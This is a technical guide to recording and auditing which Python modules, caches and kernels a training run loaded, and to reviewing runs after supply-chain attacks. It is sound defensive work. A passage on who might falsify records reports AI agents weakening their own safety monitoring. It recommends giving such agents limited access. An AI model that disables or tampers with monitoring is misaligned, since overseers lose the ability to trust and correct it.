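Adding `-f` makes Python replace existing caches even if they are current. The package installer uv can also create either kind of cache, using an environment variable introduced in *Added ability to select bytecode invalidation mode of generated .pyc*. Python's `py_compile` module defaults to checked caches if `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is set, as it often is in reproducible builds. The interpreter option `--check-hash-based-pycs always` makes Python check unchecked caches too, but does not affect timestamp-based caches.

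Neither mode protects against tampering. The hash in the header covers only the source file, so an attacker can replace the compiled code after it without changing the header. Peterson chose SipHash, a fast hash that Python already included, and wrote that its security was not a concern. A team worried about tampering can give each run an empty cache directory so that Python has to compile from source. Some already do this to get complete audit logs.

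### Hashing the bytes that Python loads

Checked caches still leave time for an edit between the import and the manifest. To remove that gap, a recorder has to hash the same bytes that Python goes on to use. Dower made this possible with a second hook in PEP 578, called the verified open hook. Python's import system opens code files through a function named `io.open_code`, and a program written in C can install a handler for it:

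1. Python is about to load `losses.py` and passes its full path to the handler.
2. The handler reads the entire file into memory.
3. It hashes those bytes and logs the path and the hash.
4. It returns the bytes to Python as a `BytesIO` object, which behaves like an open file.
5. Python compiles the code from that object and doesn't read the disk again.

An edit saved after step 2 affects neither the hash nor the code that runs. A process can have only one such handler, and trying to install another fails. The handler can also refuse a file by raising an exception.

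When Python loads a module from a timestamp-based cache, it reads only the cached `.pyc` file, so the log contains that file's hash. The record is accurate, but a reviewer still has to match the hash to source code.

There is no way to install the handler from Python code. For everyday use, a team can get much of the benefit by wrapping the method that Python's own loaders use to read files:

```python
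# loadhash.py
import hashlib
from importlib.machinery import SourceFileLoader, SourcelessFileLoader

loaded = []

def record(loader):
    original = loader.get_data
    def get_data(self, path):
        data = original(self, path)
        loaded.append((path, hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()))
        return data
    loader.get_data = get_data

record(SourceFileLoader)
record(SourcelessFileLoader)
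```

This version also hashes the bytes that Python uses. It misses modules imported before it starts. Any code in the process can undo it, so it is best for catching honest mistakes.

Both methods have gaps. Text that a program passes to `compile`, `exec` or `eval` doesn't go through `open_code`, and Dower concludes that tracing all executed source requires audit hooks as well. The operating system loads native libraries itself, so a recorder has to hash those files separately. Hashing `train.py` separately is also sensible unless a test shows that the handler receives it.

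Until 2026, the handler also missed some compiled modules. Python can import a module that has no source file if its `.pyc` file is directly in a directory on the search path rather than in `__pycache__`. The loader for these legacy files did not use `open_code`. MITRE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-2297*, published on 4 March 2026, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.7 out of 10.

In the example run, somebody could have replaced `schedule_v2.py` with `schedule_v2.pyc`, and the handler would have logged nothing for the plugin. An audit log would still contain an `exec` event for it, so a reviewer could notice that the plugin had run without a hash.

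OSV's *SourcelessFileLoader does not use io.open_code()* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the first fixed release of each version:

| Python version | First fixed release |
|---|---|
| 3.10 | 3.10.21 |
| 3.11 | 3.11.16 |
| 3.12 | 3.12.14 |
| 3.13 | 3.13.13 |
| 3.14 | 3.14.4 |
| 3.15 | 3.15.0a7, a test release |

MITRE's record, last updated in May, treats everything before 3.13.13 as vulnerable. A scanner that relies on it may wrongly flag a patched 3.12.14.

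Modules without source are uncommon but not negligible. In *Beyond Source*, Chen, Xie and Li (2026) collected 1,034,843 package files from PyPI, Python's public package index, and found compiled Python code in 7,388 of them, including 28,193 `.pyc` files with no matching source in the same package. Of the `.pyc` files without source for Python 3.8 to 3.14, about a third were standalone modules, the kind the handler missed. The rest were leftover caches, which Python ignores if the source is missing.

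A reviewer who finds such a module can try a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source from bytecode. Chen and colleagues tested decompilers on 204,904 modern files, and at least one produced source for all but three. They did not check that this source behaved like the original, so it can help a reviewer understand a module but shouldn't replace the hash in the record.

### Comparing hashes with known values

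Matching summaries show that all ranks have the same code, but that code could be wrong. To check it, a reviewer needs hashes from one of several trusted sources.

`git show "$commit:losses.py" | sha256sum` prints the hash of `losses.py` in a reviewed commit, which can be compared with the hash in the manifest. In the example run, `train.py` (A) matches the commit and `losses.py` (B) does not. `sampler.py` (C) and the plugin (D) are not in the commit. Git's file identifiers won't match the SHA-256 hashes in a manifest, because Git hashes a short header together with the contents.

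**A package's `RECORD` file.** Besides the list of a package's installed files, `RECORD` usually contains a hash and size for each. According to PyPA's *Recording installed projects*, the specification for these files, a line looks like this:

```
black.py,sha256=45IF72OgNfF8WpeNHnxV2QGfbCLubV5Xjl55cI65kYs,140161
```

`RECORD` stores each hash in a base64 encoding, so a script has to convert it before comparing it with a manifest. Checking the source files of `tokenpack` (E) against `RECORD` can confirm that they have not changed since installation. But the example run loaded `tokenpack` from its bytecode cache, and `RECORD` commonly has no hash for `.pyc` files.

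A reviewer can close this gap by compiling the verified source with the same version of Python and comparing the result with the cached code. It's best to do this in a disposable process, because damaged bytecode can crash both Python and decompilers. Chen and colleagues fed deliberately damaged bytecode to Python 3.8 to 3.14 and collected 1,009 distinct groups of crashes.

`RECORD` is also easy to falsify, because anyone who can change an installed file can usually change that file's line in `RECORD`. Kluyver (2018), in *Removing wheel signing features from the wheel library*, called the hashes in `RECORD` a foundation for security systems, "not a security system in themselves". The wheel format once allowed signatures on `RECORD`, but almost nobody used them, and Schütze and Woodruff (2025), in *PEP 815*, proposed deprecating the signature files. Python's packaging maintainers accepted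 the proposal in January 2026.

It is therefore better to take `RECORD` from a fresh copy of the package than from the training machine. Pip's `--require-hashes` option checks each downloaded package against a hash that the team put in its requirements file earlier. This works well for wheels, the ready-to-install packages on PyPI, but a wheel built locally can have a different hash each time because it contains file modification times, as pip's documentation explains. If `tokenpack` includes native code, the team should build it once and install that wheel on both machines.

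Many clusters run jobs in containers, which start from a fixed image of a file system. When a team builds an image, it can hash every file in it, and later look up each line of a manifest in that list of hashes. A module missing from the list came from outside the image. The plugin would be missing because the shared directory is not part of the image.

The known value could also come from an automated audit. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a prototype that checks a Python script's syntax and scans it for common security problems. The prototype runs inside an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel processors isolate from the rest of the machine, and produces a signed result containing the script's SHA-384 hash. If a rank later loads a file with that hash, the result applies to that file but not to other modules it imports.

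### Functions in memory

All of these comparisons would miss the replaced function (F), because every rank loads `stepping.py` exactly as committed and the file's hash matches. To detect the replacement, a recorder has to examine the function in memory.

A useful hash of a function covers its bytecode, its constants, the names it refers to, and any functions defined inside it. Hashing the bytecode alone would miss a change from 0.5 to 0.7, because the instructions refer to the number only by its position in a separate list of constants.

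The known value for an in-memory hash usually has to come from the same version of Python as the run. Chen and colleagues note that the instruction set, the layout of instructions and other parts of the format change between releases. The same `stepping.py` can therefore produce different hashes on Python 3.13 and 3.14. A reviewer would compile the committed file with the run's version and optimisation settings, hash `clip_gradients` from the result, and compare that with the hash from the rank, which would be different in the example.

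A simpler test can detect this particular change. Each code object contains the path of its source file, and for the replacement that path is `/shared/plugins/schedule_v2.py`. A script could list every function whose path differs from that of the module it appears in. Many entries would be harmless, such as functions that a module imported from elsewhere, so the script should compare this list with the one from an approved run.

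Even a full hash of the code can miss a change in behaviour. Suppose `clip_gradients` reads its limit from a variable, `stepping.MAX_NORM`. If the plugin changed that variable from 1.0 to 5.0, the model would train differently, but every function's hash would stay the same. A function's default arguments can also change without affecting its hash.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that certifies which data a model trained on. Some of the system's checking code runs in the same Python process as the training code, so the training code could tamper with it. The system hashes the bytecode of each of its own functions and repeats the hash at every call. It also copies each function's global variables, default arguments and imported modules, and rejects operations such as `eval` and `setattr`. Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort", and it does not cover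 the user's program.

The system handles training code differently. It exports the calculation for a training step as a self-contained compiled program, signs it, and replays a random sample of steps to check that they give the recorded results. If the example run clipped its gradients inside that step, the exported program would contain the plugin's version of the clipping code. This avoids having to trace every Python function, but a reviewer would have to understand a compiled program instead of `stepping.py`.

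Earlier work on hashing code at run time dealt with simpler programs. *Secure and Privacy-Aware Data Dissemination for Cloud-Based Applications* (2018) describes a Python interpreter inside an SGX enclave that hashes a program and compares the result with an expected value before running it. Native modules had to be built into the interpreter in advance, and they could not all be included at once, so a training job would have been hard to run this way. *SBOM.EXE* (2024) discusses RIM4J, a system in which a cloud application sends its client the hashes of the Java classes it loads into memory.

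### Generated code and GPU kernels

Code the run generates, such as the Python files `torch.compile` writes, has no reviewed version to compare with. These files may also differ between ranks, for example because each uses a different GPU. It seems best to list them separately, leave them out of the summary, and save their text.

PyTorch often generates GPU kernels too, the small programs that run on the GPU. It typically writes them in Triton, a language with Python-like syntax, and Triton compiles them. According to PyTorch's guide to compile caching, both PyTorch and Triton cache their results on disk, and the variable `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` controls where. A later run can load a kernel from there without compiling it.

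According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), Triton calculates the name of each directory in its cache from the kernel's source, the Triton version, the compiler options and the type of GPU. The calculation doesn't include the compiled file, so the directory's name stays the same if somebody replaces or damages that file.

According to Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026), Triton loads a matching kernel "without any additional checks". Red Hat's engineers built an extension that checks a signature first. When they overwrote part of a signed kernel with random bytes, the program stopped with an error. The extension is less useful for most training runs because PyTorch has its own loader and cache for compiled kernels, and later loads bypass the check.

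Hashing the compiled kernels is enough for a record. These files have the extension `.cubin` on NVIDIA GPUs and `.hsaco` on AMD ones. Starting each run with an empty cache directory rules out kernels left over from earlier jobs. The record should also include the value of `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE`, since setting it to 1 allows Triton to load a substitute kernel from another directory. The ready-made kernels in NVIDIA's libraries are part of native library files, so the hashes of those files cover them.

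### What hashing costs

Little published data exists on how long it takes to hash Python code. When Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, asked whether checking timestamps was faster than hashing, Peterson replied that he hadn't measured it but was sure it was. The later proposal for a `__pysource__` layout calls hashing "potentially a slow operation" and notes that data is needed.

Hashing source files probably takes negligible time. A modern processor core can calculate SHA-256 at roughly 0.5 to 2 GB a second, so a rank that loads 2,000 modules averaging 20 KB can hash all 40 MB in less than a tenth of a second.

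Native libraries take longer to hash. Baylac Jacqué (2022), in *Hot Cache*, profiled nixglhost, a tool that helps programs find a machine's graphics drivers, and found that it spent more than 98% of its time reading and hashing libraries. He replaced the hashes with each file's name, size and modification time, which cut the running time from about 3 seconds to 0.3 on a desktop. This was reasonable for a tool that people start many times a day, but it has the same weakness as Python's timestamp-based caches.

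The three seconds matter less in a training run. If a PyTorch environment loads 4 GB of native libraries, hashing them would take about 2 to 8 seconds at the speeds above, plus the time to read them. The main risk is that all the ranks read the same files from a network drive at once. In the example run, 16 ranks would read 64 GB in total. If one process on each machine hashes the libraries and shares the results with the other ranks, the total falls to 8 GB.

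## Keeping the record out of reach of the run it describes

Hashing a module as Python loads it gives an accurate record only if nothing has tampered with the code that does the hashing. The Python audit hook, the function log, the manifest and the experiment tracker all run inside the training process, or at least under the same user account. Any code that the run loads therefore has the same permissions as the code that records it. The plugin in the example run replaces `stepping.clip_gradients`, and it could replace a function in `manifest.py` in the same way. The user who launched the job also owns the log files and can edit or delete them afterwards.

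### Who might want the record to be wrong

Most differences between the committed code and the code that ran are probably honest mistakes, such as the untracked `sampler.py`. A recorder inside the process is good enough for those, as long as somebody checks for missing log files.

Researchers sometimes take shortcuts they would rather not show, such as using a colleague's unreviewed data filter the night before a deadline or tuning a model on examples reserved for testing. These are easy to hide because `runlog.py` does nothing if `RUN_LOG_DIR` is missing, and a missing log looks like a configuration error. A team can deal with most such cases with little effort if the launcher sets up the recorder, the researcher can't change the launcher, and somebody asks about every job with an incomplete record.

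A malicious insider may falsify the record as well as leave things out. If the insider controls the training code, a log written inside the process can't prove that nothing else ran. It is still worth comparing with records from elsewhere, such as a file server's log, because falsifying one record is much easier than keeping several consistent. An insider who also administers the cluster can probably reach most of those records too, so the people who write the training code should not also run the log server.

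An AI agent that writes and launches its own training jobs can make honest mistakes, and it can also interfere with the recorder without anyone having asked it to. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. It seems wise to give an agent no more access than a team would give a suspected insider, so that it can edit training code and submit jobs but can't change the launcher, the recorder or the stored logs. It also needs its own user account, because if it works under a researcher's account, the logs will attribute its jobs to the researcher.

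### Recording from the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can record what a process does without the process's cooperation. To open a file, a rank has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. Code in the rank can change the rank's memory, but it can't change the kernel's records without administrator rights or a security flaw to exploit.

The kernel doesn't treat Python source as a program. When a launcher runs `python train.py`, the kernel executes one file, the Python interpreter. The interpreter then opens `train.py` and reads it as text, using the same system call it would use for a training example. It compiles the text and runs the resulting bytecode itself, so the kernel can't distinguish the code from data. Nor can it distinguish bytecode caches from data.

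The kernel treats the Python files that a script imports as data, but it maps native libraries into memory as executable code at a process's request. When someone starts a script directly, as `./train.py`, the kernel opens that script itself and reads the interpreter's name from the first line. This doesn't change how it treats the Python files the script imports.

Linux has three recorders that work at this level.

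**The audit system.** Despite the name, this has nothing to do with Python's audit events. An administrator gives the kernel rules about which system calls to log. This rule logs every attempt to open a file in the shared plugin directory for reading:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/shared/plugins -F perm=r -k plugins
```

When a rank loads `schedule_v2.py`, the log records the file's path, the time, the process number, the user account and the path of the Python interpreter. It records these whether the program used an import statement or `importlib.import_module`, so it would have included the plugin on the Python versions whose `import` event missed it. The log doesn't contain the file's text or a hash of it. It also doesn't show whether a program imported the file or a search tool written in Python only read it.

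eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks them for safety and runs them at chosen points. A program attached to the system call for opening files can collect much the same information as the audit system. It can also filter the events, for example by keeping only paths that end in `.py`, `.pyc` or `.so`, which helps if the data-loading workers open millions of small files. eBPF programs can also attach to functions inside the Python interpreter and observe an import directly, but they then rely on memory that the training code can change. Both eBPF and the audit system can lose events under heavy load, so a reviewer should check their counts of lost events.

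**The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)** is the part of the kernel that hashes files. When a process uses a file that matches one of IMA's rules, the kernel adds the file's path and hash to a list. If the machine has a security chip called a TPM, the kernel also adds each entry to a running hash stored in the chip.

The IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* describes the rule types. `BPRM_CHECK` applies when a file is about to be executed and `MMAP_CHECK` when a process maps a library into memory. For Python source, a team needs `FILE_CHECK`, which applies whenever a process opens a file.

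IMA's built-in `tcb` policy is a poor fit for a training run. According to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, the policy measures executed programs, libraries mapped for execution, and files that the root user opens for reading. If the example run uses an ordinary account, IMA will hash the Python interpreter and PyTorch's native libraries, but none of the team's own Python files. If the run executes as root in a container, as many do, IMA may hash every file the ranks read, including the training data.

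A custom IMA rule can avoid both problems because it can be limited to a user, a file's owner or a file system, as the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* shows. A team that keeps code and data on separate file systems could therefore measure every file a rank opens on the code file system. Shared network directories need testing first, because the kernel may not notice a change made on another machine.

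The IMA documentation advises against measuring files that change often, such as logs and databases, because the TPM is slow. Source files change far less often, so this is unlikely to be a serious problem. A bigger limitation for a reviewer is that IMA doesn't measure an unchanged file again, so an entry for `losses.py` shows only that some process on the machine opened that version after the machine started. A reviewer has to combine IMA's list with the audit system's log to find out which rank opened it and when.

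### Asking the kernel whether a file may run

Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added an interface through which an interpreter can tell the kernel that it is about to treat a file as code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how it should work:

1. The interpreter opens the file and passes it to the system call `execveat` with a flag named `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`.
2. The kernel checks whether it would allow execution of the file, but does not execute it.
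3. The interpreter receives the answer. Two settings, which an administrator can lock, determine whether it must obey. One covers files and the other covers commands that a user types or passes in directly.

Both settings are off by default. The documentation still recommends that interpreters make the call and ignore the result, partly so that administrators can log the requests. This would make the interface useful for reviewing runs afterward, even on clusters that block nothing. *ima* (Zohar, 2024) extended IMA to measure files that an interpreter checks this way, so IMA's list could include imported source files without a rule covering every file that a rank reads.

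CPython does not appear to use the interface. In the forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a developer pointed out that IMA's checks on executed files miss `python script.py`, imports and `python -c`, and proposed adding the new call. Another participant replied that this was probably not "on the table", because users would expect complete security and the project doesn't have the staff to promise it, and suggested a custom interpreter with native audit hooks instead. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list support in Python, Perl and Bash as future work, and mention an early sample in spython, a separate project of Dower's.

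A team that already builds its own interpreter could make the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` call from the `io.open_code` handler that hashes its code files. However, most Python source files lack executable permission, so the kernel would reject them until someone added it. A file can also change after the check. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a proposal from August 2025, would let an interpreter prevent other processes from writing to a script it is reading.

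The interface also depends on the interpreter's cooperation. If a program reads text from a file and passes it to `exec`, the text bypasses the handler, and the kernel records only that the file was opened.

### Protecting a record after it is made

A kernel log is usually stored in a file on the training machine, where an administrator can edit it. The simplest protection is to send each entry to another machine immediately, as PEP 551 recommends. Malicious code that takes over a rank can then stop new entries but can't change those that have already arrived. The sender's credentials should only allow adding entries, or the run could delete the remote copy too. Numbering the entries and sending a message every minute makes an interruption easy to notice.

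The log server's administrator could still alter the entries. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking attempts to overwrite or delete a file until a set date. Many cloud storage services offer it, and in the strictest mode even the account owner can't move that date earlier.

A hash chain makes changes detectable on ordinary storage. Each entry's chain value depends on the entry and on the value before it. This table uses the toy hash from the manifest example (multiply by 7, add the new hash, keep the last three digits) and invented entry hashes:

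| Entry | Entry's hash | Chain value | Chain value without entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank 11 loads `losses.py` | 318 | 318 | 318 |
| 2. Rank 11 loads `schedule_v2.py` | 645 | 871 | (deleted) |
| 3. Rank 11 saves a checkpoint | 207 | **304** | **433** |

Suppose the log server sends the final value, 304, to another team. If somebody later deletes the plugin's entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 433 instead of 304 and know that the log has changed. Without the other team's copy, whoever deleted the entry could recalculate the chain and present 433 as the original. They could also cut off entry 3 and leave a valid chain that ends at 871, so the server has to send out its latest value regularly. IMA's running hash in the TPM works on the same principle.

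A digital signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a rank can read the private key, any code running in that rank can sign any record, so a separate service should hold the key and do the signing.

The key's owner can still sign two versions of a record and show them to different reviewers, or replace a record with a backdated one. A public transparency log makes this much harder to hide. Rekor, the log run by the open-source signing project Sigstore, stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left. In a log of a million entries, anyone can check that an entry is included by recalculating the root from that entry and about 20 hashes supplied by the log. The log can also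 prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Outsiders have to compare the roots they receive, because the log's operator could show them different trees. A team that doesn't want to publish its file names can submit just a hash of the record.

None of these measures can detect an entry that was false when it was written. If a compromised recorder logs the committed version of `losses.py` when the rank loaded another one, the log server will store the false entry within a second, the storage will keep it for years, and its signature and its place in the Merkle tree will pass every check. A transparency log can show that a record existed by a certain date, but the record's accuracy depends on how the recorder produced it.

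### Attestation for training runs

A company that rents a cluster, or a regulator that examines a finished model, may not trust the people who operate the machines. Either can instead verify an attestation, a signed statement about how something was produced. Some attestations come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates software from the rest of the machine. Intel's TDX, for example, isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory. The hardware measures the software that the virtual machine starts with and can later produce a signed report of those measurements. Software inside the virtual machine can add a small amount of data to the report, such as the hash of an output.

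Three recent proposals apply attestation to machine learning. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that follows a model from data preparation to deployment. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that checks signed claims before an organisation admits a model, package or dataset. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which proves that a program carried out a requested operation and that no other operation wrote the output.

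| | Atlas | Promotion gate | EVOLVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Files that enter or leave a pipeline, and the software in the TEE | Claims about data, scripts, commits, package versions, container image and outputs | Firmware, monitor and application when they load, then memory writes and calls |
| Who signs | The Atlas client, with a key generated in the TEE | Whoever issues the claims, through Sigstore | Intel's TDX hardware and signing software |
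| Assumed attacker | Cloud provider, model hub or model producer | Suppliers of compromised packages, malicious models or forged claims | Someone who controls the host machine and can corrupt the running program |
| Reported overhead | Under 8% of training time | Not yet measured | Average time per inference request rises to 1.07 or 2.13 times the baseline, depending on the model type |
| Code loaded after start-up | No tracking of Python imports | Only indirectly, through optional monitoring | Not supported, because the code is fixed at loading |

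**Atlas.** The Atlas client runs in its own container beside the training pipeline. It hashes the pipeline's inputs and outputs and signs a record of them. Each record includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a reviewer can trace a model back through earlier stages. Atlas stores the records in an extended version of Rekor. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, and a model that ranks search results. They describe the performance results as preliminary. They leave training across several machines to future work, and attestation for GPUs was incomplete. Both limits would affect the example run, which uses two machines and 16 GPUs.

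For Python imports, Spoczynski and colleagues seem to overstate what Atlas can do when they write that it monitors execution continuously and makes it possible to detect undeclared dependencies. The prototype gets its information from Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines, which reports events such as a step starting or producing a file, but not imports in the middle of a step. Atlas would therefore probably hash `schedule_v2.py` only if somebody had declared it as an input. The team could save the run's manifest as an output for Atlas to sign, but the manifest would still come from inside the training process.

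**The promotion gate.** Tan and colleagues wrote a short position paper and have not yet reported any experiments. Their signed claims are tied to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach them to a different one. For the example run, the claims would include the commit and a list of package versions, which would leave out `sampler.py` and the plugin. They would also include a checksum of the training logs. If the team wrote its manifest to those logs, the signature would protect the manifest too.

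The gate can use signals from other security tools, such as outgoing network connections, new processes and unexpected file writes, but importing the plugin may not cause any of these.

**EVOLVE**, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, addresses a weakness in earlier systems, including Atlas. A report on what a TEE contained at start-up can't show that an attacker took over the program later. EVOLVE's compiler changes the program so that most memory writes, and all calls whose destination is decided at run time, go through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether all its writes were permitted, and whether all its calls were permitted. It puts the flags in the signed report with the input and output, and a verifier accepts the result only if all four are set.

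Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so a billion of them would add more than eight minutes. The average time per request rose by 7% for decision trees and more than doubled for small neural networks, because the networks did little calculation between writes. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that hardware is still the practical choice, since the cryptographic alternative can take 518 to 4,200 times as long as training, even for logistic regression, a very simple model.

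EVOLVE is far from covering a training run. Its tests ran inference on a CPU, with models of at most 29 MB compiled into C code. Support for large language models and GPUs is left to future work, and the monitor can't observe what a GPU writes to memory. Python would add another problem, because EVOLVE checks machine code, and at that level Python bytecode is data, just as it is to the kernel. The original `clip_gradients` and the plugin's replacement would both run through the same interpreter, so the monitor would probably flag neither.

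## Using the records to review a run afterwards

People who review a training run usually want to know one of three things: which runs loaded a particular file or package, whether the code that ran matched the code that somebody had reviewed, or what changed between two runs. All three are much easier to answer if the team copies its records into one database as they arrive, instead of leaving 208 log files in a folder for every run. The queries below assume four tables:

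- `runs` has one row per run, with its start and end times, its container image, the number of process logs the launcher expected and the number that arrived.
- `packages` lists the name and version of every package in each image.
- `modules` has one row for each module that a process loaded, with its name, path and hash.
- `reviewed` lists the name and hash of every module in the reviewed commits and approved packages.

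### Which runs loaded this package?

This question usually follows a security warning. Suppose that attackers publish a malicious version of `tokenpack`, 0.3.2, at 09:00 on Tuesday 2 June 2026. (The package, the dates and all the numbers in this example are invented.) The package index removes it at 13:00, but by then the team has built it into a container image, which nobody replaces until 17:00 on Thursday. The query therefore has to cover two and a half days, although the package was available for only four hours:

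```sql
SELECT r.run_id,
       r.logs_expected - r.logs_received AS logs_missing,
       EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM modules m
               WHERE m.run_id = r.run_id
                 AND (m.name = 'tokenpack'
                      OR m.name LIKE 'tokenpack.%')) AS imported
FROM runs r
JOIN packages p ON p.image = r.image
WHERE p.name = 'tokenpack' AND p.version = '0.3.2'
  AND r.started < '2026-06-04 17:00'
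  AND (r.ended IS NULL OR r.ended > '2026-06-02 09:00');
```

The last two lines select every run that overlapped the window, including runs that are still going and have no end time. The team gets these results:

| Group | Runs |
|---|---|
| All runs that overlapped the window | 1,200 |
| Had some version of `tokenpack` installed | 300 |
| Had version 0.3.2 installed | 90 |
| Had 0.3.2 installed and imported it | 31 |
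| Had 0.3.2 installed, with every log present and no import | 53 |
| Had 0.3.2 installed, with no import found but at least one log missing | 6 |

If the malicious code runs only on import, the team should immediately replace every password and access key that the 31 runs could read. It should do the same for the six runs with missing logs, because a missing log may belong to the only process that imported the package. The other 53 are probably safe, as long as the recorder had no gap like the one that hid `import_module` calls from older audit logs. A team with only a list of installed packages would have to treat all 90 as exposed.

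Searching by version can miss copies, such as one that somebody put in the shared plugin directory or installed with `pip install` inside a container that was already running. If the warning includes hashes of the malicious files, a second query can search `modules` for those hashes under any name or path.

### When an import query is the wrong query

The difference between installed and imported packages mattered in December 2022. According to PyTorch (2022), anyone who used pip to install PyTorch's nightly test builds on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received a malicious package called `torchtriton`. Somebody had registered that name on PyPI, and pip installed PyPI's copy instead of the genuine one on PyTorch's index. The malicious package contained a program that uploaded environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It ran only when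 other code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default, so a record of imports could have shown many of the people who installed the package that the program had never run.

PyTorch's developers learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, five days after the start of the window. They published the malicious file's hash and a one-line command that looks for the file. The command finds the package's directory without importing it, so it does not trigger the malware, but it checks only the current environment. If a researcher had deleted the affected environment on 29 December, the command would print "You are not affected" even if a job had imported `triton` on 28 December.

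A search for runs that imported LiteLLM would not have found every run exposed to the March 2026 attack. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains how the two malicious versions the attackers published differed. In version 1.82.7 the malicious code was in `proxy/proxy_server.py`, so it ran only if a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also included a start-up file, `litellm_init.pth`, so every Python process in an affected environment ran the malware, whether or not it imported LiteLLM. If the invented `tokenpack` release had worked like version 1.82.8, the team would have had to treat all 90 runs as exposed.

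An audit hook installed through `runlog.pth` would have started too late to record this, because Python has long processed the `.pth` files in a directory in alphabetical order, and `litellm_init.pth` comes before `runlog.pth`. A kernel log of opened files would still contain the malicious file's name.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report of malware in LiteLLM arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to use the latest version instead of a fixed one. According to Trend Micro, the attack was discovered because a bug in the malware started an endless chain of child processes and crashed a machine. Without that bug, the malware might have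 gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. If PyPI's figure starts from the same time, the packages stayed available until about 13:11. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed before 16:00, which was safer than relying on its 40-minute estimate.

The update also includes two scripts, contributed by users, that search the logs of automated jobs on GitHub and GitLab for the malicious versions. They are a real example of the first question, and they could miss victims in several ways:

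- They search only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so they would miss an installation by a job that started at 13:00.
- The search pattern allows one hyphen or equals sign before the version number. It matches `litellm-1.82.8`, which pip prints, but not `litellm==1.82.8`, which the installer uv prints.
- If a log has expired or the user lacks permission to read it, the scripts skip the job. If they find nothing elsewhere, they print "No matches found", as they would if every log were clean.

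A job that starts from a ready-made image may also have no installation messages in its log. The scripts were still useful because they appeared within a day or so and could check a whole organisation at once. But a team that ran them and found nothing would need to know how many logs the scripts had skipped.

A month later, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a framework for organising training code. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that they put the malicious code in the package's `__init__.py`, so any import would run it. A reviewer should therefore search the import records for versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 under both `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`. NewMaxx uses the first name, while OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) uses the second. OSV's entry mentions both versions in its text but includes only 2.6.3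 in its list of affected versions.

### Did the run use the reviewed code?

Answering this requires hashes of the modules the run loaded, preferably taken at the moment of loading. The query lists every combination of name and hash that is not in the reviewed code:

```sql
SELECT name, sha256 FROM modules WHERE run_id = 'run17'
EXCEPT
SELECT name, sha256 FROM reviewed;
```

For the example run, the results would look like this:

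| Code | In the results? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `train.py` | No | The hash matches the commit |
| `losses.py` | Yes | The commit has the same name with a different hash |
| `sampler.py` and `schedule_v2.py` | Yes | No reviewed version exists |
| `tokenpack` | Yes, if the recorder hashed the bytecode cache | The approved package has hashes only for its source files |
| `stepping.py` | No | The file matches, although the plugin replaced one of its functions |

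The reviewed hash for `train.py` needs to be listed under both `__main__`, the name Python gives it in the ranks, and `__mp_main__`, the name it has in the workers. The reviewer also needs the function log to find the replaced `clip_gradients`.

An empty result can mean either that everything matched or that the run has no records, so a reviewer should compare the expected and received logs before running the query. It is usually harmless if the run never loaded a reviewed module, but this is worth investigating if the module was supposed to do something important, such as remove private data from the training examples.

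Package version numbers are a poor substitute for hashes because they stay the same when somebody edits an installed file. According to PyPI, `pip freeze`, which many teams use to record their environments, lists only names and versions.

After attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM packages directly to PyPI, the project's developers had to check whether earlier releases were also compromised. They couldn't do this by reading the git repository, because the malicious code had never been in it. They downloaded the earlier releases, hashed each one, searched it for signs of the malware and compared its contents with the corresponding commit. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the developers found no signs of compromise in the last 20 releases and that an outside firm reviewed the work. The developers had finished within about three days of the attack.

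### What changed between two runs?

Someone whose latest model is worse than the previous one wants to know what is different. The query is the same as before, with the last line changed to select the modules of the earlier run:

```sql
SELECT name, sha256 FROM modules WHERE run_id = 'run17'
EXCEPT
SELECT name, sha256 FROM modules WHERE run_id = 'run16';
```

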